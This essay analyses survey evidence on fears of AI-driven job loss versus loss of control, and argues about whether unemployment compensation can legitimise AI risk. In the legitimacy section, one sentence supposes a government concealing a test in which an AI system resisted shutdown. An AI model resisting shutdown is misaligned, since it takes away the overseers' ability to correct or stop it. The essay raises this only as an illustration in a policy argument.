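These questions set very different thresholds for concern. The AP-NORC questions are about priorities, and someone can want AI kept under human control without expecting it to escape that control. An AI agent that emptied someone's bank account would count as harm in the CBS poll but would not threaten human survival. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that they are "somewhat concerned".

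Party affects how dangerous Americans think AI is, but doesn't seem to separate people who care about protecting workers from people who care about controlling AI. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly. Yet similar shares of both parties prioritize protecting workers, and the same is true of keeping AI under human control.

### Which fear is more common

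To compare the two fears, researchers have to ask the same people about both in similar terms. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, did this in Sweden between June and October 2024. Of their 1,026 respondents, 41% thought AI would lead to a very large increase in unemployment, and 34% thought it would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control.

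The gap was wider for the near future. Within ten years, 28% expected the rise in unemployment and only 10% expected the uncontrollable machines. (AI has advanced a great deal since then, so Swedes may now expect both sooner.)

The 34% figure for Swedes and Quinnipiac's 73% for Americans come from different questions, so the difference can't simply be credited to the Swedish welfare state. The Swedes had to say that AI *will* escape control, while the Americans only had to be concerned that it could threaten human survival.

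Differences in question wording also make it hard to tell how much fear of catastrophe has grown. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites older surveys in which 12% of Americans feared catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI, while 53% of people worldwide expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. The rise from 12% to 73% is probably too large for wording alone to explain, but some of it must come from the newer question being easier to agree with.

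Fear of job loss and fear of catastrophe were about equally common in a May 2024 US survey. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 adults how much various outcomes of AI concerned them. 39% were very or extremely concerned about a threat to a job they had trained for and enjoyed, and 37% about robots becoming sentient or conscious. The second figure is only a rough measure of catastrophic fear, because a sentient robot need not be dangerous. More people, 57%, were this concerned about fake photos and audio in elections.

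### Why two large majorities settle so little

If exactly 80% of Americans held each of the two views in the AP-NORC poll, between 60% and 80% would hold both. The share would be 60% if the 20% who don't prioritise workers were entirely different people from the 20% who don't prioritise human control, and 80% if they were the same people. If the two views were independent, it would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

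So a majority must hold both views, but they could still be strongly connected, unconnected or even opposed. A correlation coefficient puts a number on this. It is 1 if two answers always go together, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if people who give one answer are less likely to give the other. For two yes-or-no answers, it is the difference between the actual overlap and the overlap expected by chance, divided by a measure of how much the answers vary:

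correlation = (share with both views − 0.64) ÷ √(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2)

| Share with both views | Correlation | Prioritise control, among people who prioritise workers | Prioritise control, among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.25 | 75% | 100% |
| 64% | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 72% | 0.5 | 90% | 40% |
| 80% | 1 | 100% | 0% |

All four rows would produce the same headline. AP-NORC could count the overlap because it asked the same people about both priorities, but Labow reports only the separate totals.

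The possible range is even wider for people's fears about their own jobs. TechSpot reported in March 2026 that 30% of employed Americans feared AI would make their job obsolete. If 73% of employed Americans are concerned about human survival, the share with both fears could be from 3% to 30%, which is between a tenth and all of the workers who fear for their jobs.

### One fear or two

With more questions, researchers can use factor analysis. Suppose AP-NORC had asked two questions about workers and two about control. Factor analysis would look for a smaller number of underlying attitudes, called factors, that could produce the correlations between the four answers.

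If every pair of answers correlated at 0.6, a single factor, perhaps a general worry about AI, would be enough to explain the correlations. If answers to the two worker questions correlated at 0.6, and so did answers to the two control questions, but the correlations between worker and control answers were zero, there would be two unrelated factors. If the correlations between worker and control answers were 0.3 instead of zero, there would still be two factors, but they would correlate with each other at 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5. Finding two factors therefore doesn't show that different people have the two fears.

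Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that existential and immediate risks belonged to different factors. They count job losses, bias and misinformation among the immediate risks. People therefore seem to distinguish the two kinds of risk, though the article does not report how closely the two factors correlate.

Other researchers measure both fears on one scale. *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*, a study of social media use, uses a short questionnaire that averages people's agreement with three statements: that they fear AI, that it will destroy humankind, and that it will cause many job losses. Palm and colleagues similarly combine concerns about sentient robots, the threat to jobs and six other issues.

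Researchers often justify such scales with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people's answers to all the questions rise and fall together. But alpha also rises with the number of questions. For a scale with *k* questions, it implies roughly this average correlation between them:

average correlation = alpha ÷ (*k* − (*k* − 1) × alpha)

The three-statement scale has an alpha of 0.77 in the social media study and 0.66 in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*. These values imply average correlations between the statements of about 0.5 and 0.4. Palm and colleagues' scale has a higher alpha, 0.87, but it has eight questions, so the average correlation between them is also about 0.5.

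A high alpha is also compatible with several distinct fears. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students, used a 21-question scale with an alpha of 0.95. Its analysis nevertheless supported four separate factors, one of which was anxiety about job replacement. (None of the four was about extinction.)

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* reports a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. Its four-question scale covers extinction and harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations. It doesn't cover jobs. The scale's alpha was 0.88, which implies an average correlation of about 0.65 between the answers. Fear of extinction therefore seems to be closely related to a more general belief that AI is harmful. But people agreed more that AI might harm future generations (an average of 5.07 on a scale from 1 to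 7) than that it was likely to cause extinction (3.86).

### Do the same people have both fears?

The Swedish survey gives the clearest answer. Fors Connolly and colleagues used latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. They found three groups:

- An optimistic group, 47% of the sample. In this group 21% expected mass unemployment and 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence.
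- An ambivalent group, 42% of the sample, in which 70% expected mass unemployment and 65% uncontrollable superintelligence.
- A sceptical group, 11% of the sample, who expected little from AI, good or bad.

The analysis assumes that the answers are unrelated within each group, so it also implies how many people expected both dangers:

0.47 × 0.21 × 0.11 + 0.42 × 0.70 × 0.65 ≈ 0.20

The sceptical group adds less than one percentage point. Across the whole sample, 41% expected mass unemployment and 34% expected AI to escape control, so if the two expectations were unrelated, 14% would hold both. The correlation is about 0.3. Roughly half of those who expected mass unemployment also expected AI to escape control, compared with a little under a quarter of everyone else.

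The same people tend to have both fears, but many have only one. About half of the Swedes who expected mass unemployment did not expect humans to lose control of AI. Only a quarter of those invited took part, and they may have had stronger opinions about AI than the rest.

The overlap doesn't show that one fear causes the other, since worries about jobs and control may both be part of a wider expectation that AI will do harm. In the ambivalent group, 69% also expected AI to do great damage to democracy, compared with 14% of the optimistic group. But 81% of the ambivalent group expected AI to produce major medical breakthroughs, so they were not simply hostile to it.

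Some people may also worry more in general. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The more alarmed a group was about AI, the more serious its members considered dangers on their local roads, such as speeding and impaired driving. AI has little to do with these dangers, so the most likely explanation is a general tendency to see danger, which an unemployment benefit would probably do little to change.

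A small survey in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* seems to show a stronger link between the two fears. The average anxiety score was 9.35 among people who strongly feared that AI would soon replace their job and 5.85 among those who strongly disagreed that they had this fear. But only 26 people strongly disagreed, and the averages for the other groups were close together, between 8.4 and 9.4. Psychologists also use "existential anxiety" for worries about death and the meaning of life, so someone with a high score may not expect AI to kill everyone.

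People can separate AI's effect on themselves from its effect on society. Jacobs found that workers in Britain and the United States thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, while workers in Denmark and India thought the opposite. People who valued their job mainly for its status worried more about their own job and less about society. Those who worked mainly for the money worried most about society. The questions about society covered jobs, the economy and politics but not loss of control, so even when the worries are largely economic, the people who worry about their own job are partly different from those who worry about society.

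### Who is more afraid

If the same kinds of people had both fears, a common cause would be more likely. The best test would compare how well traits such as income and education predict each fear in the same sample. The available studies instead measure three different things. Palm and colleagues use their mixed scale of eight concerns. The Swedish study compares the optimistic group with the ambivalent group, which was much more likely to expect each danger. The 2023 American survey measures support for bans on smarter-than-human AI, on the very large data centres that could train it, and on sentient AI.

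| | Mixed concerns, United States | Ambivalent instead of optimistic, Sweden | Support for bans, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | Slightly more concerned | Not included | More supportive |
| More education | No clear difference | Less likely | No clear difference |
| Women | More concerned | Less likely | More supportive |
| Politics | No clear difference by party | Not included | Conservatives more supportive |
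| More knowledge or experience of AI | Less concerned | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Income is the only factor that has the same direction of association in every study that included it, and that direction is the opposite of what the compensation hypothesis would suggest. Women were more concerned than men in the United States, but in Sweden men had about 1.5 times the odds of being in the ambivalent group. The political pattern may also have changed since 2023, when conservatives were more supportive of bans. By September 2026, Democrats were more likely to consider AI's risks very serious.

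Education might affect the two fears differently. Highly educated Swedes had 1.7 times the odds of being optimistic rather than ambivalent, but in the OECD's 2024 survey, the share who thought AI was likely to take their own job was about the same at every level of education. University may make people more confident that humans will control AI without making them feel their jobs are any safer. This is only a guess, because the Swedish result could also come from graduates being less worried about democracy or unemployment in general.

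Fear of displacement varies by occupation. Jacobs found that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. If fear for one's own job led to fear of catastrophe, white-collar workers should also worry more about humans losing control of AI. None of the three studies in the table tested this.

Trust is more closely related to fear of harm from AI. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, people who had more trust in AI technology saw less risk of extinction and other harm (a correlation of −0.43), as did people who had more trust in AI companies (−0.39). If low trust causes fear, it could affect many Americans, since only 24% of those in the Quinnipiac University Poll had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

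The correlation with trust in governments was −0.31, which might suggest that a state that pays benefits reliably could also reduce catastrophic fear. But the correlation shrank to −0.12 when *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* combined this trust with answers to two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. People who believe that governments can regulate AI are evidently not much less afraid of it. They may doubt that governments will use that power, or they may fear AI for reasons that regulation wouldn't remove.

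### Whether the fears lead to different demands

The four-question risk scale in that survey, which includes extinction but not jobs, was the best predictor of support for restrictions. With controls for trust and demographics, each one-standard-deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with an increase of 0.59 standard deviations in support for bans and 0.49 in support for slowing AI development.

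People who fear losing their own job also want restriction, but the kind they favour most in the OECD's data is a robot tax. A person could sensibly want that tax but not a ban on smarter-than-human AI, or the reverse. The tax would do little to stop a company from building a dangerous system, and the ban would not protect the job of a translator whose work today's models can already do.

A survey would need to ask about both fears and both policies to find out whether people see it this way. If the fears lead to separate demands, people who are afraid only for their jobs should support the robot tax much more than the ban, and people who are afraid only of losing control of AI should support the ban much more than the tax.

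Some people want AI safety rules without fearing catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 25% were not concerned about human survival, so at least 11% wanted the standards without that concern. They may have been thinking of fraud, bad medical advice or faulty self-driving cars. Reducing fear of catastrophe would not necessarily make them want fewer rules.

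### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version of this argument, in which such talk creates hype and investment that draw attention away from present harms. The paper replies that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction.

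If attention were limited in this way, people who became more afraid of extinction would worry less about jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people from the United States and Britain. Each person read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or read nothing. The table shows how the headlines about existential risks changed people's ratings, compared with reading nothing.

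| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe. If anything, they also made people think it is more capable of immediate harm, though only the February increase was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

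The exception is the fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in May, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi did not find it again in a larger survey in June, and the June result makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The simple average of the two experiments is a fall of about 0.16 points.

This is evidence that any distraction is small, which a study too small to detect one could not have provided. It covers only what individuals think just after reading some headlines. It also groups immediate risks together, so the average could hide an effect on worry about jobs alone.

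Parliaments and research funders may behave differently from individuals, because they have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are affected. A minister who spends the year on a treaty about superintelligence could neglect unemployment insurance even if voters cared about both.

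For social insurance, a more informative question is whether reading about job losses makes people more afraid of extinction. If it does, reducing fear for jobs might also reduce fear of catastrophe. A chart in Hoes and Gilardi's article shows how people who read about immediate risks rated existential risks, but the text doesn't report a test of whether those ratings differed from the control group's. Their data are public, so someone could run that test. A new experiment with headlines only about jobs would be better, because the immediate-risk headlines also covered bias and misinformation, which might frighten people in other ways.

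### Catastrophic fear can change on its own

Arguments about AI itself can quickly raise fear of catastrophe. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed attendees of a March 2026 Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The roughly hour-long event consisted of a talk by Soares, who co-wrote the book; a moderated conversation that included counterarguments; and audience questions.

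Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. Most gave the same answer both times, but 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it.

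People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical, and there was no comparison group. Some may have raised their estimates because they had just heard an author argue for higher ones. Still, nobody's job or unemployment benefits changed during the evening, so something other than economic security must have changed their answers.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia's experiment is stronger evidence because it assigned ChatGPT use at random. Using it made people less likely to consider AI a serious threat to humanity but hardly changed their fear for their own jobs.

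Fear of catastrophe can therefore change a good deal while fear of job loss stays about the same. This makes it less likely that fear of catastrophe is mainly a by-product of worry about work. Worry about work could still contribute to it, because people can fear the same thing for several reasons.

### Are economically secure people less afraid of catastrophe?

A direct test would need a survey that measures both people's views on catastrophe and what they would live on if they lost their job. Funke's study has data on people's benefits, but the only fears it measures are economic. The Swedish study measured views on uncontrollable AI but did not include income in its analysis.

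Income is the closest substitute, since people with high incomes usually have more savings. Palm and colleagues found that concern about AI rose slightly with income, by 0.04 points on their seven-point scale for each higher bracket. The estimate is precise enough to make a noticeable fall unlikely. In the 2023 survey, people with higher incomes were also more supportive of banning advanced AI. If financial security made people less worried about catastrophe, both concern and support for a ban would probably have fallen as income rose.

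This is some evidence against a large calming effect. However, Palm and colleagues' scale mixes catastrophe with other concerns, and their analysis adjusts for trust in science and use of ChatGPT, through which money might influence fear. Income is also a poor measure of insurance, because flat or capped benefits replace a smaller share of a high earner's pay.

There is no comparable evidence on whether welfare-state generosity affects fear of catastrophe. Of the people Jacobs surveyed in four countries, Danes were the least afraid that AI would replace them, which fits the idea that generous insurance reduces fear of displacement. But Jacobs did not ask about extinction or loss of control. Without a study of those fears, we can't conclude that Danish benefits reduce them or that they have no effect.

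Even so, the Swedish data suggest that any effect through worry about jobs would be small. People who expected mass unemployment were about 27 percentage points more likely than others to expect uncontrollable superintelligence. Suppose, generously, that the whole difference exists because the first belief causes the second. If a policy then persuaded a quarter of those who expected mass unemployment, or about 10% of the population, that it would not happen, the share who expected to lose control of AI would fall by:

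0.10 × 27 ≈ 3 percentage points

This would lower it from 34% to about 31%. Unemployment benefits would probably lower it less, since they don't make job losses or a catastrophe less likely. A benefit could still have a larger effect if it changed something else, such as trust in the government.

The OECD could test this cheaply by adding the Swedish question about uncontrollable machines to its Risks that Matter survey. Researchers could then match the answers to household benefits, as Funke did, and compare people with similar jobs and earnings who would receive different amounts in benefits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between well-insured and poorly insured people, they would need about 1,400 people in each group, a small fraction of the survey's usual sample.

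## What compensation can and cannot make legitimate

Suppose better unemployment benefits made people more willing to accept AI but barely changed their fear of catastrophe. A government could then have public support for going ahead with AI and still be wrong to do so. Political theorists use "legitimacy" in two senses that separate these questions. An authority is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people accept its right to decide, even when they dislike a decision, and in the normative sense if they have good reason to accept that right.

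Surveys measure only descriptive legitimacy, which is whether people regard an authority as legitimate. A government that hid a test in which an AI system resisted being shut down might be very popular as long as the test stayed secret.

People can have at least three reasons to accept a decision:

- Results: the decision leaves them better off, or at least no worse off.
- Fair procedure: those who decide follow known rules, listen to the evidence and have no private stake in the outcome.
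- Having a say: the people affected can influence or reject the decision, for instance through an election or a union.

Compensation improves results, but it doesn't supply a public purpose or a chance to object. When a government takes someone's house to build a railway, it normally has to pay the market price, show that the railway serves the public and let the owner object. An official who seized the house for a friend would wrong the owner even after paying the full price.

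### What the companies have offered

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sets out nine groups of policies for three levels of disruption. One policy is Automation Adjustment Assistance, which Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance. They suggest starting with about $700 million a year, similar to the older scheme's budget, and adjusting the amount with displacement. If the budget had to grow, a tax on the AI revenues of very large companies could pay for it. Anthropic published these ideas but says they don't necessarily represent its own positions.

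The starting budget of $700 million is small. If American unemployment rose by one percentage point, about 1.7 million more people would be out of work, and the budget would give them roughly $410 each.

Anthropic (2026) made recommendations of its own in June, in an economic framework for the United States:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies; wage insurance; training grants |
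| About 10% | Automatic extensions of unemployment insurance; monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; possibly a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund and new taxes |

The payments to people looking for a first job would fill a gap, since young graduates lost most when Danish firms that adopted AI cut back on hiring. In the worst case, Anthropic thinks benefits should move towards the same amount for everyone, whatever they used to earn. That is less reassuring for professionals, since Funke's study found that well-paid people felt particularly threatened by automation in countries with flat-rate benefits.

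Under the framework, Anthropic would also support government limits on how fast firms displace workers if unemployment reached around 10%, provided the limits applied to every firm.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its own paper in April 2026, summarised in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. Eleven of the ideas are about the economy, including benefits that expand automatically once disruption passes a set threshold. The other nine are about safety and accountability, such as audits of the most capable models and plans for containing a dangerous one.

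The paper also proposes trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*. This could save jobs as well as give people time off. If AI did a fifth of the work in an office of 100 people, they could all keep their jobs by working 32 hours a week instead of 40. But the employer would save nothing on wages, so it would have little reason to agree unless a union or the law forced it to.

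OpenAI's public wealth fund would invest in AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's paper does not specify where the money would come from. In *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels points to an earlier suggestion by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that companies above a certain value should hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year.

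Ten companies worth $1 trillion each would put $250 billion a year into such a fund, or about $735 per American. If the shares returned 4%, each person would receive about $29 a year from the first contribution and about $290 after ten contributions. A fund like this would give everyone a stake in AI, but for a long time it would replace very little of a lost salary.

Neither company presents money as a replacement for safety rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* pairs its economic framework with one that would let the government block dangerous deployments, and calls them "two sides of the same challenge". Critics doubt that OpenAI means what it says. Fortune (2026) reported that some called its ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", while Tech Policy Press called the paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing presented as policy.

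### What legislators have proposed

Democrats in Congress introduced at least three bills between August and October 2026:

- Representative Greg Casar's bill is a response to the threat of mass unemployment, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). It would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that models process, and spend the money on jobs in construction, infrastructure and care, as Osmonbekov reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026).
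- Senator Mark Kelly's bill would set up a trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. Taxes on technology companies would pay for it, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026).
- Senator Ron Wyden's bill would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, as Blake reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026). The current limit is generally 26 weeks.

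Wyden's bill is the closest of the three to ordinary social insurance. Because it would improve general unemployment benefits, workers would not have to prove that AI took their jobs.

Its 8.5% threshold could leave many people waiting, though. If AI put 2 million Americans out of work for good, unemployment would rise by only about 1.2 points, say from 5% to 6.2%. An entire occupation could disappear without triggering the 52 weeks. Anthropic's 10% tier has the same problem, although the company also wants governments to watch wages and the number of people in the labour force.

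Some supporters of Senator Mark Kelly's AI bill want workers to have influence as well as money. In his *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Teamsters president Sean O'Brien praises the bill for "putting working people at the table". Norway's agreement on workplace AI also gives workers a say.

### Who should write the settlement

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay from Free Systems, the political scientist Andrew Hall objects to the companies' role. He compares their plans to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not yet begun. The companies would cause the disruption and want to keep their position after it, so they have a stake in the terms. The people on the other side have not organised or decided what they want, since most still have their jobs. They might take the money and ask for more, or reject the deal.

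Hall also argues that lasting social contracts come from conflict. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from strikers and more radical politicians. Denmark's labour settlement of 1899 fits this account. If AI causes mass unemployment, Hall expects people to demand far more than the companies now offer, including bans on AI in some industries and a requirement that workers consent to automation.

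Hall would prefer the companies to publish better data on displacement. They could also commit in advance to share profits and compensate workers if measured unemployment passed a threshold. But someone would have to choose the threshold and the payment, and if the companies chose them, the original objection would apply again.

The best reply is that only the decision to adopt a proposal needs authority. Companies often draft ideas for laws. If a parliament debates one, changes it and passes it, the law rests on the parliament's authority. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) invites people to "choose among" its ideas "through the democratic process". Gardels thinks the companies have filled a gap left by unimaginative politicians, who should now turn the ideas into policies that serve the general interest.

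History doesn't entirely support Hall either. Bismarck's government introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s, partly to weaken the socialist movement, and the system outlived the German Empire. (Then again, Bismarck might not have bothered without a socialist movement to worry about.)

The reply is convincing as long as legislators are free to rewrite the offer. But a company that funds the research, hosts the discussions and owns the data can influence which options look realistic. OpenAI also asked the public for comments, received more than 400 and stopped taking them about two months later. OpenAI decides what to do with those comments, so the consultation gives people much less of a say than a vote would.

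The objection has weakened somewhat since May, when Hall could find no state or federal bill that responded to mass displacement with populist measures. Casar proposed the token tax three months later, so elected politicians, whom voters can remove, are now making offers of their own.

### Why money cannot settle a risk of death

Social insurance pays benefits after a loss, which is too late for anyone killed in an AI catastrophe. But people do accept money to risk their lives. Roofers earn more partly because their work is dangerous, and they receive the extra pay before any accident. Could a government pay everyone in advance to accept the risk from AI?

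It would be extremely expensive. American regulators typically value preventing one death at $10 million or more, largely on the basis of the extra pay that people require for slightly more dangerous jobs. At $10 million, a 1% chance of death would require:

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

For 340 million Americans, this comes to $34 trillion, roughly what the US economy produces in a year. The 1% is an illustration, not an estimate. The real price would be higher, because people demand disproportionately more as a risk grows. People in other countries would also have to be paid, and future generations could not collect anything.

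Even if the money existed, compensation alone would not make AI risk legitimate. A roofer's extra pay makes her risk acceptable because she can turn the job down. If someone forced her onto the roof, the same wage would not make the risk acceptable. Nobody in Denmark or Kenya can turn down the risk that a system built in California escapes human control.

Asking for everyone's individual consent is not realistic either, since a single objector could then stop any technology. Governments allow airports and chemical plants without the agreement of each person who lives nearby. What they can seek is collective consent, through institutions that people are able to influence. For a risk of catastrophe, that consent means little unless:

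- people know what experts think the risk is and how much they disagree
- safety rules reduce the risk, and someone other than the developer checks that the developer follows them
- a public authority can stop a system before anyone releases it, or stop its development
- the people in charge are accountable for unsafe conduct even when nothing has gone wrong yet.

The last condition is necessary because lawsuits come too late. The threat of having to pay damages can make a manufacturer of self-driving cars more careful, but it can't deter a company from risking a disaster that would leave no courts to award them. Even after a smaller disaster, victims can't recover more than the company and its insurers can pay.

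Someone who thinks a catastrophe is practically impossible could accept this whole argument and still believe that good unemployment benefits are enough. The disagreement would be about the size of the risk. Developers have a financial interest in a low estimate, so someone else should make the official estimate.

### Does financial security improve consent?

Income protection might still help people decide about AI. In a 1944 speech that Hall quotes, Roosevelt warned that hungry and unemployed people are "the stuff of which dictatorships are made".

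Someone who will lose her home unless she finds work this month has little time to think about safety audits, and she may support almost any project that comes with a salary. If a company offers to build a data centre in her town, she is hardly free to oppose it, but she would be if she had two years of benefits. Insurance can therefore make people's agreement more voluntary. It may also increase their trust in the government, if the money arrives on time.

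The evidence on this is indirect and mixed. In a survey of seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with more income and education were more supportive of regulating AI. But those with high income, high education and a professional or managerial job had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than everyone else. The survey measured preferences, not how carefully people had thought about them, so it can't show whether secure people make better decisions.

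It is also unclear whether trust in government is linked to support for regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link, but the American AIMS survey did, perhaps because its question was specifically about trust in the government to regulate AI.

Insurance plausibly helps democracy, and that would be a good reason to improve benefits even if they did nothing for acceptance of AI. But insurance is not a substitute for consent, because even calm, well-informed citizens have not consented to anything if nobody has asked them.

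### Four combinations

A government can insure people against job loss or not, and can have serious safety rules for advanced AI or not. Each combination leaves people with a different complaint:

| | No safety rules | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| **No insurance** | "We bear the losses and the danger while others make the money." | "You made AI safe for everyone and left us to pay for it." |
| **Insurance** | "You paid us for our jobs but never asked us about the danger." | "We lost work that mattered to us, and had no say in how it happened." |

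With neither, an insurance claims handler who loses her job to AI has good reason to object, and some people whose own jobs are safe would probably support her.

If the government has safety rules but no insurance, she is less likely to die in a catastrophe but no better able to pay her rent. She could even lose her job sooner under good rules, because her employer might be more willing to hand claims to a system that an independent auditor had approved.

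With insurance but no safety rules, a worker who loses her job to AI can pay the rent but still faces a danger she never agreed to. People could easily mistake this combination for a fair settlement, since those most likely to protest about their jobs would already have received compensation.

Having both benefits and a vote would address an American worker's most serious complaints, but not all of them. Benefits don't restore her status or give her a say in how her employer uses AI. A worker in Kenya would be even worse off, with no American benefits, no vote in American elections and the same exposure to a global catastrophe.

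If a government can manage only safety rules or social insurance at first, the case for safety rules is stronger, provided the risk of catastrophe is more than negligible. This is because it can repay lost wages later, with interest, but could not compensate anyone for human extinction. Waiting would still hurt people who need the money now, and there is no obvious reason a rich country could not do both.

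### What people want from regulators

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey is the best evidence on which kinds of AI regulation people prefer. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States each compared nine pairs of proposals in a conjoint experiment, with three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

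Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. In the remaining 57%, the gap must have been about 21 points (12 ÷ 0.57), so respondents chose safety over innovation by roughly 60% to 40%.

Preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong, and they varied between countries:

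| | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
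| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |

People wanted governments to write the rules for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between governments and firms for the workplace. Perhaps they see an employer's use of AI as partly the employer's business, which would make a negotiated agreement there easier to accept than a private agreement about weapons.

The experiment did not include compensation or the risk of losing control of AI, so it cannot show how people would trade one against the other. It also did not mention the costs of regulation. Gallego and Kuo, in *Preferences over AI Regulation*, tested arguments about AI regulation in six countries in 2024 and found that, in most policy areas, mentioning the costs of regulation reduced support more than any other argument.

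*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults on whom people trust, using a panel run by RAND, a research institute. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48% chose 10.

The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose an institution, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business, ahead of private firms or the US government alone. For each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23% higher.

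Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people may have meant that nobody should operate such systems, or that they trusted no one on the list. This matters for legitimacy because a government can persuade undecided people more easily than people who have rejected every option. The question is also about who should run AI systems, so someone who chose a partnership might still want the government to regulate it.

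A June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), made people choose between policies:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% to 24% |

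Most voters would rather stop the development of more powerful AI than let it continue without rules, but most would also choose rules over a ban. Their acceptance of AI seems to depend on safety rules, much as the compensation hypothesis says it depends on compensation. The poll's wording probably increased support for the rules, since it described them as preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, which few people would oppose.

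### Would insurance weaken support for safety rules?

Some people who want safety rules may be worried mainly about their own livelihood. Lundgren and Tallberg found a stronger preference for safety among people who expected AI to affect them personally. If insurance made people expect less harm to themselves, some might stop caring about safety rules.

There is also evidence against financial worry being the main motive for supporting AI regulation. In the seven countries, support had no significant association with occupation, though some occupations are far more exposed to AI than others. If financial worry were the main motive, support should also fall as income rises, but it did not.

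Even a fairly large effect would leave a majority. Suppose 30% of the voters who chose mandatory standards over no regulation were afraid for their own jobs, similar to the share among employed Americans in March 2026. If better benefits led a quarter of them to change their minds, support would fall by:

78 × 0.30 × 0.25 ≈ 6 percentage points

That would still leave 72% in favour.

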